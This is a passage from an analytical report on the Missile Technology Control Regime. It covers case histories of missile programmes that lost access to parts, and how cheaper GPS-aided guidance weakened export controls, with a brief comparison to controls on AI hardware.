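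The delivery figures are uncertain because governments usually arrange missile sales in secret, and the CRS warns that its sources vary widely in accuracy. The figures also leave out parts, materials and factory equipment, for which no comparable public data exist. A country that stops importing missiles because it has bought a production line therefore drops out of the data, even though it has become more capable.

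### Why buyers stopped buying

In 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments cooperate to stop and search suspicious cargoes. Pollack's figures show no meaningful change in missile shipments after that, because the trade had already collapsed a decade earlier. Some officials nevertheless attributed the collapse to interceptions. In 2005 the Danish ambassador in Washington said that missile shipments had fallen significantly since the initiative began, and the State Department endorsed the claim.

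Better concealment by North Korea is also an unlikely explanation. Governments intercepted more of its missile-related cargoes in 1996–2000 than in any other five-year period, mostly parts and materials. Seizures of missile goods then fell sharply, while seizures of other North Korean weapons, such as tanks and rocket-propelled grenades, rose. If North Korea had become better at hiding its cargoes, both should have fallen. This evidence is only suggestive, because intercepted cargoes are not a random sample of what North Korea ships.

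Pollack argues that demand fell for several reasons. Iran and Pakistan had bought production technology as well as missiles, so they no longer needed to import complete systems. Syria and Egypt also shifted away from complete systems and bought mostly components. Less capable buyers, such as Yemen and the United Arab Emirates, had already acquired the few dozen missiles they wanted for prestige or deterrence and had little reason to buy more except to replace old ones.

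The Gulf War of 1991 gave governments another reason to lose interest in ballistic missiles. Iraq fired them at four countries and still lost, and Saudi Arabia's new Chinese missiles failed to deter the attacks. American aircraft, cruise missiles and missile defences made a stronger impression. Deliveries fell after 1993, which fits a drop in orders after the war, because missiles are usually delivered within two years of a contract.

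American pressure also mattered for countries that depended on the United States. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could get advanced Western aircraft and missile defences, and buying missiles from North Korea or China put their relationship with the West at risk. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scuds to Yemen. The United States let the delivery go ahead after Yemen promised it would be the last. This pressure is hard to separate from the MTCR, because the regime gave American diplomats an agreed standard to cite, but the threat behind it came from the United States.

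North Korea's sales provide the best test of whether demand fell. North Korea had few scruples about its customers, did not follow the MTCR and needed foreign currency. Yet it made more than 80 per cent of its 1987–2009 deliveries by 1993, and the CRS recorded none to the Middle East in the following five years. Since North Korea was still willing to sell, the drop in its sales suggests that there were fewer buyers. The same reasoning does not apply to the Soviet Union, which dominated the trade in complete missiles during the 1970s and 1980s, because its supply also fell after it collapsed in 1991, for reasons that had little to do with export controls.

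Both of these explanations would appear in the delivery data as a fall in imports, but they differ in how they affect the number of countries that can threaten others with missiles. The threat shrinks if a buyer loses interest, but it grows and becomes harder to control from outside if the buyer learns to build missiles itself.

### Programmes that governments gave up

Supporters of the MTCR usually point to the missile programmes that ended during its first two decades. Spector's list of these programmes covers most of the states that the Arms Control Association names and adds Taiwan, as well as the missiles that Bulgaria, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic eliminated. Spector acknowledges that outside events, such as changes of government and better relations with neighbours, helped in virtually every case, but argues that the regime allowed diplomats to take advantage of them because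 it had already established that governments ought to stop the spread of missiles.

If Spector is right, the credit cannot simply be divided between the regime and the outside events, because both may have been necessary. A new government might have kept its missile programme without diplomatic pressure, and the old government might have resisted the same pressure.

Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, a specialist in international security, is much less favourable in the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, an assessment of the regime's first twenty years. Sidhu calls the MTCR's achievements in limiting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by restricting the missiles that carry them "minimal at best and dubious at worst". Sidhu accepts that the MTCR helped to reduce missile programmes in some countries, and that the technology embargo contributed in the strongest cases. But domestic politics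 and improved regional security mattered at least as much in Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa, and about $2 billion a year in American aid influenced Egypt.

Sidhu also argues that the regime encouraged some programmes. India, for example, justified its missile work partly as a way to become less vulnerable to foreign embargoes. Sidhu also cites a series of missile tests by Israel, India and Pakistan between 1987 and 1989. The timing is weak evidence, since a missile that flew within two years of the regime's announcement was almost certainly in development before it. The regime may have helped these programmes keep their funding, but it did not start them.

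Karp agrees that politics mattered but regards this as part of the regime's success. In Karp's account, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and others stopped because their governments had come to accept that missiles should not spread, and because membership brought better relations with the West and easier trade in advanced technology. Technical failure was not the reason, Karp argues, and several of the countries that gave up long-range missiles went on developing space rockets. Brazil and South Korea each joined after getting something in return for their restraint. Brazil had secured American help for its space launch programme, and South Korea had won permission to build missiles within the MTCR's limits.

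Much of the disagreement comes from writers applying different standards. The Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* cites a report for the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, which found that the MTCR had not achieved its core purpose of preventing the spread of missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction. North Korea alone is enough to support that conclusion. The finding does not contradict Karp, who asks whether fewer countries have such missiles than would have them without the MTCR, and whether those that do got them later.

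### The 1995 intelligence estimate

In November 1995, US intelligence agencies predicted in National Intelligence Estimate 95-19 that no country beyond the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a missile within 15 years that could threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous US states. They based this partly on their expectation that the MTCR would remain "a substantial barrier" to countries that wanted ballistic missiles. Republicans in Congress who wanted a national missile defence accused the agencies of playing down the threat for political reasons.

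The first review came from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) lists the MTCR's continued effect among the estimate's hidden assumptions. The agencies had presented this assumption as a judgement based on facts, but the auditors found no body of evidence for it in the estimate. They also objected that the agencies had made their main prediction with complete certainty and had not explored what would happen if their assumptions were wrong. Richard Speier, one of the regime's designers, helped the auditors identify these assumptions.

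Congress also required a review by an independent panel chaired by former CIA director Robert Gates. In the CIA's *NIE 95-19* review (1996), the panel cleared the analysts of political bias but criticised them for placing "too much of a burden" on the MTCR. It argued that Russia and especially China had held back ICBM technology mainly out of self-interest rather than fear of international disapproval. The panel still considered the MTCR a positive influence because members had agreed which technologies to withhold and had imposed political penalties on violators.

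The panel nevertheless thought the prediction was sound, and that the technical case for it was stronger than the agencies had made it. China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs, and India more than 15 to develop a satellite launcher. A country that bought all the important parts would still have to make them work together, build a warhead that survived re-entry, and spend several years on flight tests. Even allowing for foreign hardware and technical help, the panel considered a home-built ICBM unlikely before 2010.

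The prediction held. In 2012, Karp wrote that North Korea had still not successfully tested a rocket with ICBM potential. But this is little evidence of the MTCR's effect, because the panel had expected the same result for technical reasons. If an ICBM takes 15 or 20 years to develop even without export controls, the controls did not cause most of the wait.

The Chinese and Indian programmes are not clean baselines either. In a paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, a panel that Congress set up after the dispute, Cupitt reported that officials involved in missile programmes in China, India, Ukraine and Russia had indicated that multilateral export controls delayed some technologies, blocked others and raised the price of many. Earlier controls may therefore have caused part of the long development time that the Gates panel treated as normal.

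### Cost, quality and delay

Cupitt's interviews also provide some of the more direct evidence that controls raised costs. One Chinese official said that "our lab does not get the US technology we want". Such statements show that a buyer had to pay more for an item or do without it, but not that the lack of that item was what limited the buyer's work. An official may also blame foreign controls for delays that had other causes.

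*U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) concludes that the MTCR "slowed dramatically" the spread of missiles in its first ten years by making them more expensive and politically harder to develop. The article also reports that the controls worked badly at first. Western European companies, including some in member states, supplied a missile project that Argentina was pursuing with Egypt and Iraq. In January 1989, a Pentagon official complained of having tried for two years to get the Commerce Department to control mixers for rocket propellant. Any dramatic effect must therefore have come mostly after 1989. Members tightened the rules and the regime grew in those years, but the outside events that complicate every other assessment also took place then.

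The evidence that the MTCR limited the quality of missiles is somewhat stronger. The Congressional Research Service reports that many analysts credit the MTCR with keeping countries from advancing beyond Scud-based technology. Pollack, who doubts that supply restrictions explain the fall in sales, accepts that the regime and China's parallel promises reduced the range and sophistication of the missiles that developing countries could buy. The missiles still on the market were mainly short- and medium-range models with liquid fuel, which are relatively difficult to maintain and operate. Knox's inventory also supports the conclusion that quality was limited.

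Buyers' aims, which the Gates panel thought the 1995 estimate had neglected, may explain some of this pattern. A government that wanted only to terrorise a city might have settled for a Scud even if something better had been for sale. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the countries still building missiles as fewer, poorer and less technologically advanced than those of twenty years earlier, so their missiles would probably have been simpler even without export controls.

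The national totals cannot show how many years of delay the MTCR caused, because they contain T₁ but not T₀. Mistry (2003) argues in *Beyond the MTCR* that the regime may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build ballistic missiles but cannot prevent the state from eventually building them. Karp similarly concludes that the controls can slow but not stop countries such as Iran and North Korea, which have little interest in joining the international system that the MTCR represents.

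Karp expects technical barriers to keep falling as rocket technology ages and electronics, components and manufacturing improve. This makes the political side of the regime more important over time, but the governments that respond to political incentives have mostly given up their programmes already. The MTCR now has to deal mainly with governments that do not respond to them, and there it relies mostly on the shrinking technical barriers.

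## How missile programmes responded when parts were denied

Governments that could not buy a missile part seldom gave up straight away. They tried other sellers, smuggled the part, settled for a simpler missile or learned to make the part themselves. The histories of individual programmes show how well each response worked and how long it took.

### Condor II

The Condor II was a ballistic missile that Argentina developed with Egypt and Iraq, and it became the MTCR's first major target. The project grew out of Argentina's defeat by Britain in the Falklands War of 1982. France stopped selling arms to Argentina early in the war, leaving it with only five of the French Exocet missiles it relied on. Argentina's air force then decided to build a missile that could carry 500 kg for 1,000 km and hit the Falklands from the mainland. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile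 Overview*, Iraq agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the project's multibillion-dollar cost, with Egypt as middleman.

Most of the technology came from Western Europe. Consen, a group of companies based in Switzerland, managed the technical work, and more than 150 European engineers took part. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile Chronology* (2010) summarises an internal Consen document from June 1987 that named the main suppliers. West Germany's MBB was to supply guidance systems, Italy's SNIA-BPD the motors and fuel, West Germany's MAN the launch vehicles and France's Sagem the navigation equipment. All four companies were based in countries that had announced the MTCR two months earlier. The document also named Bofors, a Swedish arms maker. Sweden did not join the regime until 1991 and Switzerland until 1992, so neither had yet promised to apply its rules.

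Some suppliers came under pressure before the MTCR existed. In June 1985 an MBB director told an Argentine general that political pressure at home and abroad prevented the company from continuing, but offered to move the project abroad and have a group of MBB experts work in the client's country. Early in 1986, 150 scientists from Germany, France and Italy arrived at a newly finished complex at Falda del Carmen, and in August 1987 Argentina's president signed a secret decree accepting the transfer of missile production from abroad. Pressure on a European company therefore helped move skills and production to the buyer, which the MTCR's ban on exporting missile factories was supposed to prevent.

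Enforcement tightened in 1988. Italian officials found four fins for the missile, and the government ordered them destroyed under American pressure. By the end of the year the Italian supply of fins had stalled, so the project's managers decided to make both fins and airframes in Argentina. Consen meanwhile began sending technology through a second office in Monaco, where the rules were looser. US authorities charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born smuggler, who later pleaded guilty to illegally exporting about 200 kg of carbon fabric used in rockets. The Defense Intelligence Agency told prosecutors that the missile's completion was "doubtful" without the goods Helmy's ring bought. But the agency wrote this for a criminal case, and the prosecution had an interest in showing that the goods mattered.

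Members still enforced the rules unevenly. The United States resumed technology exports to SNIA-BPD in April 1988, although American and British officials had only months earlier accused the company of supplying the Condor II. Italy charged nine of the company's former employees in 1989, but the case collapsed in 1992 because the exports had taken place before Italy passed the relevant law.

Guidance was probably the input that limited the Condor II programme. Work stopped late in 1988 because engineers could not get the guidance and control systems to work together. The CIA later judged that international pressure, the MTCR and technical difficulties had virtually halted the programme by July 1989, and that guidance and control problems had prevented a first flight test. The engineers may have lacked the skill to integrate the equipment more than the equipment itself, since American officials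 were looking for missing French guidance systems in 1992 and Argentina surrendered two electronic guidance systems in 1993. However, the head of the air force insisted that the missile had never had a computerised guidance system.

It is hard to say how much of the delay the MTCR caused. The programme had already missed its goal of a test launch by the end of 1985, more than a year before the regime began. It was later stuck on guidance for about two years, from late 1988 until Argentina cancelled it in 1990. Engineers with full European support might have solved the problem sooner, but no record shows how much sooner.

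Iraq also stopped paying in 1989, and by September the Argentines had halted work on guidance for several months for lack of funds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview cites an estimate by Mistry that continuing alone would have cost Argentina at least $6.6 billion, when the country had hyperinflation and was behind on its foreign debt. The overview links Iraq's withdrawal to the cost of its war with Iran and a dip in oil prices, while Sidhu, in the Arms Control Association's retrospective, attributes it to Iraq's decision to build missiles at home. Egypt left at about the same time, after American pressure and the Helmy scandal.

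The political decision to end the programme came last. Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in July 1989, and two months later a Pentagon official told the head of the air force that Argentina would get no credits or assistance unless the programme ended. Menem publicly promised to continue it. By November 1990, according to a CIA report that FAS describes, Menem had officially terminated the programme, but the air force resisted and did not give up the last guidance equipment until September 1993. Earlier that year the United States had agreed to let Argentina buy advanced computers, nuclear technology and aeronautical guidance systems. Argentina joined the MTCR in November 1993.

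By then some of the technology had spread. In August 1993 UN inspectors found three plants in Iraq identical to those at Falda del Carmen, along with two rocket motors whose serial numbers matched Argentine production. Argentina's defence minister denied having transferred Argentine technology, saying the technology was "fundamentally German".

### Iraq's substitute and its search for gyroscopes

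Iraq modified Soviet Scuds to fly further rather than wait for the Condor II. By April 1988 it was producing three of these a day, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Its engineers had started with almost no experience of such missiles and reached this rate in about eighteen months. Iraq later acknowledged that MTCR restrictions had hampered its joint project for a two-stage missile. The restrictions affected the quality of Iraq's missiles more than their number. Robert Walpole, a US intelligence official who had followed the Condor II, told the Senate in 1999 that a finished version would have made North Korea's missiles of the time "look like toys".

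Lower quality did not put off every buyer. In September 1989, the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi asked Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, for the Condor II missile, according to a memoir by one of Menem's ministers. Menem objected that it had no guidance system. Gaddafi replied that even an unguided missile would be useful if it alarmed the Americans enough.

After the Gulf War, the UN limited Iraqi missiles to a range of 150 km and banned Iraq from importing parts for longer-range ones. Rolf Ekéus, who headed the UN inspectors, told the Middle East Quarterly that gyroscopes were the "bottleneck" for Iraq's longer-range missiles. A guidance system needs gyroscopes to measure the missile's rotation and accelerometers to measure its acceleration.

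Russia had a surplus of guidance instruments because it was scrapping submarine missiles under an arms reduction treaty. *The Mystery of the Sunken Gyros* (Orlov and Potter, 1998) gives the fullest account of how Iraq obtained some. Wi'am Gharbiya, a Palestinian-Jordanian businessman, signed a contract with an Iraqi missile company in the early summer of 1993 and flew to Moscow that September. The first samples reached Baghdad late that year. In November 1994 a delegation of Iraqi missile experts visited Russian companies and signed dozens of preliminary agreements for engines, designs, training and production equipment. By mid-1995 Gharbiya had agreed to buy about 80 sets of guidance instruments from a missile dismantling institute near Moscow for $120,000. A front company bought them from the institute, a purchase that was legal inside Russia, and the export papers described them as "micromotors".

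The instruments flew to Jordan on commercial flights, and some went on to Baghdad in July 1995. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons procurement, defected. A week later an Iraqi official ordered subordinates to throw some or all of the equipment in Baghdad into the Tigris. Jordan seized the instruments still in Amman on 10 November after an intelligence tip, and in December Iraqi divers working under UN direction recovered more from the river.

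| | Gyroscopes | Accelerometers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived in Jordan | 240 | 240 |
| Seized in Jordan | 120 | 120 |
| Recovered from the Tigris | 33 | 26 |
| Missing | 87 | 94 |

With three gyroscopes and three accelerometers in each set, the missing instruments would be enough for about 30 missiles. Accounts differ on the numbers. Early reports described the seizure as 115 gyroscopes worth an estimated $25 million. An earlier 1998 article, *800 Russian Gyroscopes to Iraq* (Orlov, 1998), put the sale at 800 gyroscopes. According to the later article, 80 sets contained about 800 components, of which only 240 were gyroscopes. The magazine's printed edition also misprinted the 80 sets as 800. The lower figures are more credible because they come from the later investigation and fit the number of parts in each set.

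Accounts also disagree about whether the instruments worked. Russian experts examined six that divers had pulled from the Tigris and said that rough dismantling had made them useless, although water had also damaged two. Orlov inferred that two of the six had worked before they went into the river, and estimated that about 270 of the supposed 800 gyroscopes had been usable. A sample of six is far too small to support this estimate, and if the total was 240, a third would be only 80. Orlov and Potter think that some of the instruments, and perhaps most, had worked, because Iraq had insisted on having samples tested at a Moscow factory before shipment. Russian officials had reason to call the goods scrap, because that made the export look less serious.

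Most of the larger deals failed. *Iraq Sought Russian Arms Technology* (Hoffman, 1998) gives as reasons the seizure in Jordan, Gharbiya's arrest in Baghdad and possible intervention by Russian security services. Energomash, a rocket-engine maker that had supposedly promised Iraq complete production technology, denied that any meetings took place. After two years of smuggling, Iraq had obtained at most a few dozen sets of guidance instruments and had no proven ability to use them.

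The MTCR deserves little credit for this, because it has no power to impose an embargo or send inspectors into a country, as the UN did in Iraq. Russia joined the regime in the same year as the shipment, but Russian prosecutors closed the criminal case in 1998 without charges, partly because the new criminal code contained no explicit penalty for exporting missile parts. The smuggling also resumed. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, cites a former diplomat who said embassy staff had brought small missile components from Moscow through Damascus from 2001 until the war.

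### Programmes that ended in a bargain

Brazil's main project was a satellite launcher, the VLS, which the regime treated as a potential missile. Brazil had already used civilian rocket technology in military missiles and sold arms to Iraq and Iran. The United States persuaded France not to supply engine technology for the launcher, and Bowen reports that the embargo nearly halted the project. This happened even though Brazil had reportedly acquired guidance technology on the black market from Western Europe, Russia and the United States.

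When Brazil sent rocket casings to the United States for heat treatment, the Pentagon thought the work violated American policy, but the State Department argued that cancelling it would weaken Brazil's president, who favoured non-proliferation. The administration sent seven casings back to Brazil.

In September 1993 the Clinton administration offered to let any country keep its civilian rockets and apply to buy parts for them if it gave up its offensive missiles, adopted export controls and joined the regime. Brazil joined on these terms in 1995. Argentina had agreed to give up the Condor II before the offer, so it lost its space launcher as well. Critics in Congress feared that the regime would become a "missile supermarket" for countries that joined in order to build larger rockets. The embargo had held back Brazil's launcher, but legal access to foreign parts was evidently not enough to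 make it work, since it failed on its first two flights, in 1997 and 1999.

South Africa depended on Israel for rocket technology. The United States threatened Israel with sanctions and the loss of defence business, and Israel agreed to follow the MTCR Guidelines. The United States also imposed two years of sanctions on South Africa's state arms company. South Africa then ended its space launcher programme, about two years before it joined the MTCR in 1995. It said it did so to open the way to membership and to avoid building a launcher that could not compete commercially. American officials had made the same commercial argument, citing a RAND study they had commissioned that called the economics of a new launcher "miserable". According to Bowen, this argument also helped persuade Taiwan and South Korea to suspend their space launcher programmes.

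In 1979 South Korea accepted a 180 km limit on the range of its missiles in return for American parts and technology. By the late 1990s it wanted to abandon the agreement, because of North Korea's missiles and because the limit was holding back its civilian rockets. Alberque and Wright (2021) report in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* that the bargain that brought South Korea into the MTCR in 2001 allowed it longer ranges, and that the United States lifted all remaining limits in 2021. The agreement therefore held South Korea to short ranges for 22 years and to some limit for 42, much longer than any shortage of parts delayed the Condor II. But South Korea kept developing missiles during that time. According to the Arms Control Association's retrospective, both South Korea and Taiwan turned to advanced cruise missiles after giving up ballistic ones.

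### India's cryogenic engine

India wanted a cryogenic engine, which burns fuel stored at very low temperatures, to put heavy satellites into high orbits. Late in 1990 the Russian space agency agreed to sell India both engines and the technology to produce them. The Soviet Union had promised a few months earlier to follow the MTCR Guidelines, and Moscow argued that the sale was consistent with that promise. The United States disagreed and imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian organisations involved. It also said Russia could enter the commercial satellite launch market and take part in the international space station only if it cancelled the deal. In mid-1993 Russia agreed to deliver the engines but withhold the production technology.

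India used a Russian engine when it first launched its new rocket, the GSLV, in April 2001. Its first launch with an Indian engine failed in April 2010, and another succeeded in January 2014, more than twenty years after Russia had agreed to withhold the production technology. The refusal accounts for only part of that time, because India would have needed time to learn to build the engines even with Russian help. If we assume that would have taken eight years, the refusal delayed India by about twelve. Each extra year India would have needed anyway reduces the estimate by one.

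The refusal was also incomplete. Bowen cites reports that Russia kept transferring engine technology in 1993 after promising to stop, and completed 60 to 80 per cent of the planned transfers. If these reports are right, India had much of the information it needed and still took two decades to develop the engine. Practical experience of building and testing the engine may have been harder to get than the documents.

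The delay affected India's satellites much more than its weapons, because its military missiles did not use cryogenic engines. Karp reports that India tested the Agni missile in 1989 and by 2012 was developing a version with a range of about 5,000 km. Bowen believes that the missile programme would have been much further along by 1997 without the embargo, but gives no estimate in years. India and Israel had both started their programmes long before 1987 and used Western technology while it was still available, which helped them develop many of the embargoed items themselves.

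### North Korea and Iran

North Korea and Iran started from the Soviet Scud, which the founders of the export control regime had not expected to contain. According to the traditional account, North Korea obtained Scud technology from Egypt around 1980, learned to produce the missile, and enlarged it to make the Nodong, which it tested in 1993. It then developed longer-range rockets. In this account, the export control regime came too late to stop the first steps and could only withhold the technology for later ones. In 1997, Bowen expected North Korea's economic crisis to make those later steps difficult, and therefore thought cutting off foreign suppliers was still worthwhile.

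Karp describes evidence against the traditional account. In October 2010 North Korea displayed a missile, the Musudan, that appeared to derive from a Soviet submarine missile rather than the Scud. A later analysis concluded that North Korea had relied on Russian missiles and technology even for the Scuds and Nodongs it exported. Stricter controls would have achieved little after the 1980s if North Korea had developed its missiles mostly at home, but stricter Russian enforcement could have slowed it down for much longer if it had continued to depend on Russian supplies. Either way, North Korea took about 25 years to get from the Nodong test to demonstrating an ICBM. Nobody knows how much of this time was due to controls and how much to the difficulty of the task and the country's poverty.

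The United States also tried to bargain with North Korea. They held missile talks in April 1996, and North Korea cancelled a Nodong test that November, reportedly under American pressure. The United States wanted North Korea to end its missile programme and follow the MTCR Guidelines, and could offer to relax economic sanctions. But relations deteriorated after a North Korean submarine entered South Korean waters, and missile exports were one of North Korea's main sources of foreign currency.

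Iran bought Scuds from North Korea, then the technology and parts to make them. In January 1997 reports emerged that it had also received parts, plans and production technology from Russia for an old Soviet missile with a range of 2,000 km. The CIA said that China had given Iran's programme many kinds of help in the second half of 1996.

Specialists disagree about how far Iran still needed these suppliers. American diplomatic cables alleged that Chinese-made exhaust vanes, a small rocket part, were still reaching Iran through North Korea in 2010. Karp takes such shipments as a sign that Iran still depended on imports. The missile expert Uzi Rubin argues that Iranian industry had already advanced too far for export controls to stop it, and that imports only sped it up. The shipments alone do not show who is right, because a country may import a part it can make itself if the foreign one is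 cheaper or better.

### From refusal to home production and export

These programmes suggest a typical sequence. After a refusal, a government first looks for a seller in a country with weaker rules or enforcement, or has the part smuggled. If that fails or takes too long, it uses an older or simpler technology it already has. It also starts making the part at home, which takes longest but protects against later refusals. Once it can produce the whole missile, it may become an outside supplier, selling missiles or production technology to others.

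| Programme | Main obstacle | Response | Observed hold-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condor II | Guidance, then money | Rerouting, smuggling, some production in Argentina | About 2 years stuck on guidance | Cancelled in 1990 without a flight |
| Iraq after 1991 | Gyroscopes | Smuggling | 2 years to obtain a shipment | Half of the gyroscopes seized, 87 missing |
| Brazil's space launcher | Foreign technology | Black market, then membership | Near standstill until 1995 | Launcher kept, military missiles given up |
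| India's cryogenic engine | Production technology | Russian engines, then home production | 20 years, including normal development | Indian engine flew in 2014 |
| North Korea | Disputed | Home production, probably with Russian technology | About 25 years from Nodong to ICBM, including normal development | Missiles and production technology exported |

The hold-ups in the table include time that each programme would have needed anyway, so they do not equal the delay T₁ − T₀. They still show that refusal had the most effect on complete systems that engineers had to integrate and test. These caused much longer hold-ups than individual parts, which smugglers could obtain within months or a few years. Of the programmes in the table, only North Korea's went through the whole sequence, and Iran later followed it. The steps also overlapped, as when Condor II's managers were making parts in Argentina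 while Consen looked for new routes through Monaco.

Export is the most damaging step for a regime, because a programme that survives being denied parts can help several others avoid the same denial. According to the traditional account, Egypt gave North Korea its first Scud technology, and in 1996 North Korea sent Scud technology and spare parts to Egypt. In 2000 Israeli and American intelligence sources reportedly believed that Egypt had also passed Condor project technology to North Korea. In the Arms Control Association's retrospective, Sidhu partly blames the regime for these second-tier suppliers too, but North Korea had begun with the Scud years before the regime existed.

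### Bargains or scarcity

Whether a shortage of parts or political bargains stopped missile programmes matters for other controls, because a government can withhold parts without offering anything in return. Bowen credits Argentina's cancellation of the Condor II largely to the technology embargo and American diplomatic pressure, but Karp rejects the idea that countries gave up their missiles because of technical failure.

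The order of events suggests that scarcity played a role in the Condor case. The project was stuck on guidance in late 1988, before Menem took office, Iraq stopped paying or the United States threatened to withhold credits. Menem was therefore giving up a missile that did not work and that Argentina could not afford to finish, which made the American offer easier to accept.

A shortage of parts did not end the programme by itself. Argentina and Iraq were partners in developing the same missile and faced the same refusals from suppliers, yet Argentina gave up long-range missiles while Iraq continued with modified Scuds. Argentina needed foreign credit and wanted better relations with the United States, whereas Iraq had just fought an eight-year war in which both sides fired missiles at cities. The comparison is imperfect, because Iraq also had Scuds to modify and oil to pay for the work, but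 it suggests that a shortage of parts could halt work on a particular missile without changing a government's wish for long-range missiles.

The bargains also depended on scarcity. Membership was valuable to Brazil because the regime had been withholding parts it needed. South Korea accepted its range limit in 1979 in exchange for American components, an offer that would have been worth little if it could have bought them elsewhere. As more suppliers appear and parts become cheaper, members have less to offer. Alberque and Wright argue that a state willing to pay the price will probably get its missiles, and that the MTCR can prevent or reverse this only when members add other incentives or punishments. The evidence fits a combined explanation in which refusals slowed programmes and raised their cost, and governments that wanted something from the United States then agreed to stop.

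An agreement to give up a missile programme lasts only as long as both sides want it, and the engineers' skills usually outlast the programme. In 2007 Argentina tested a small rocket called Tronador as a step towards a satellite launcher. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology cites researchers who said that the organisations building it employed former Condor engineers, some of whom had returned from the United States to work on it.

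## Controls on guidance parts, cruise missiles and drones after prices fell

Guidance problems stalled the Condor II in 1988, and Iraq was still smuggling gyroscopes in 1995. By then guidance was getting cheaper, because the American Global Positioning System (GPS) let anyone with a receiver find their position. GPS helped cruise missiles and drones most. A cruise missile flies like a small unmanned aircraft, so it can correct its course all the way to the target, whereas most ballistic missiles can steer only while their engines burn, in the first few minutes of flight.

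### Why inertial navigation drifts

An inertial navigation system works out a missile's position without any outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes in the missile's speed, gyroscopes track which way it is pointing, and a computer adds up the changes to get first the speed and then the distance travelled. Errors in the measurements add up too. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, the calculated position after a time t is wrong by

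½bt².

If b is a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the error is about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Gyroscopes also drift, and a heading error of half a degree puts a missile about 9 metres off course for every kilometre it flies.

Better instruments drift more slowly but cost more. According to *Navigation Equipment*, a chapter of an older US government handbook on the MTCR list, much of the price of a missile-grade gyroscope or accelerometer comes from the extensive tests its maker must run on each unit.

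American cruise missiles corrected for drift by comparing the ground below them with stored maps. *The Neglected Dimension* (Gormley, 2002) says other countries found this hard to copy because the maps relied on secret reconnaissance satellites, a mapping organisation was prohibitively expensive, and governments strictly controlled exports of the equipment.

Satellite navigation removed the need for all of this. A satellite position may be several metres out, but the error does not grow during the flight. The inertial instruments only have to track movement between satellite positions, which cheap ones can do. But errors build up rapidly again when the satellite signal is unavailable, as *Analysis of IMU Rotation Effects on Inertial Navigation System Errors* explains.

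Until May 2000, the US government deliberately degraded the GPS signal for civilian users. This control on guidance affected every civilian receiver at once and needed no export licences. In 2002, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service told a Senate subcommittee that the standard signal was accurate to better than 10 metres anywhere in the world (Bolkcom 2002). Degrading the signal again would achieve much less today, because Russia and China run their own satellite navigation systems.

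### How much cheaper guidance became

In 2002 an accurate inertial system for a commercial aircraft cost about $150,000, according to Gormley. A less accurate one cost about a third as much. Adding a GPS receiver made the cheaper system far more accurate than the most expensive inertial system alone. Gormley estimated that a country buying this combination could advance its guidance technology by 15 years.

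Both prices are from the same year, so they show a saving but not how fast costs fell. To estimate the cost-decline factor r, we have to assume how long the fall took. Gormley wrote that cheap systems combining GPS with inertial instruments had been widely available for less than a decade. If the cost of a given accuracy fell threefold over ten years, r was about 1.12, and if it did so over five years, r was about 1.25. The true figure may be higher because the cheaper system was also much more accurate, although the price of the receiver would offset some of the saving.

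Bolkcom's testimony gives a trend over time for weight but not for price. A typical set of three gyroscopes, three accelerometers and their electronics weighed 25 pounds in 1988 and about one pound in 2002, a fall of about 1.26-fold a year.

| Measure | Yearly factor | Delay if cost falls at this rate and a control raises it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a given accuracy, threefold fall over ten years | 1.12 | 21 years |
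| Price of a given accuracy, threefold fall over five years | 1.25 | 10 years |
| Weight of the instruments, 1988–2002 | 1.26 | 10 years |

These rates are close to the 1.3-fold yearly improvement in AI hardware alone and far below the estimates for AI as a whole, under which the same delay would last between about seven months and two years. By this measure, missile guidance should have been much easier to control than AI is. But the calculation leaves out the most important change, the replacement of secret maps by satellite signals. Most countries could not have bought that kind of accuracy at any price before GPS, but afterwards they could buy it for tens of thousands of dollars. A steady rate of decline does not capture such a jump, and anyone in the 1980s who used past prices to forecast how long a control would last would have missed it.

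Complete weapons also became affordable. Bolkcom reported in 2002 that the most capable cruise missiles, such as the American Tomahawk, cost more than $1 million each, but many others sold for less than $400,000 and some for $250,000 or less. A Soviet-designed Scud had cost about $1 million in 1991. Gormley estimated that converting a small aircraft into a crude cruise missile would cost perhaps $50,000. Each American Patriot interceptor cost between $2 million and $5 million, as much as 10 to 25 cruise missiles at $200,000 each.

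Cheap airframes existed by the Second World War. Bolkcom cites estimates that Germany's V-1 flying bomb cost about $3,000 in 2002 dollars, but it was barely accurate enough to hit a city. Satellite navigation made cheap missiles accurate enough to hit airfields, ports and headquarters.

### Satellite guidance for ballistic missiles

Arthur and Kemp (2025), in *Emerging Accuracy of Ballistic Missile Guidance Systems*, examined whether satellite signals could do the same for intercontinental missiles. They simulated complete flights on a range of trajectories, with errors from the instruments, the atmosphere and irregularities in the Earth's gravity. They repeated the calculation many times with different random values for the uncertain quantities, a method called Monte Carlo sampling, and traced how much each source of error contributed to the miss distance. They compared inertial navigation,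 satellite navigation and a combination of the two, for warheads that could and could not manoeuvre on the way down.

The MTCR's founders had worried about a missile with an error of 10 km. A missile that combined the two kinds of navigation could determine its position to within a metre over intercontinental distances, according to a summary of the results in Science & Global Security's *In the Journal*. That accuracy could make it possible to hit a precise target on another continent with conventional explosives.

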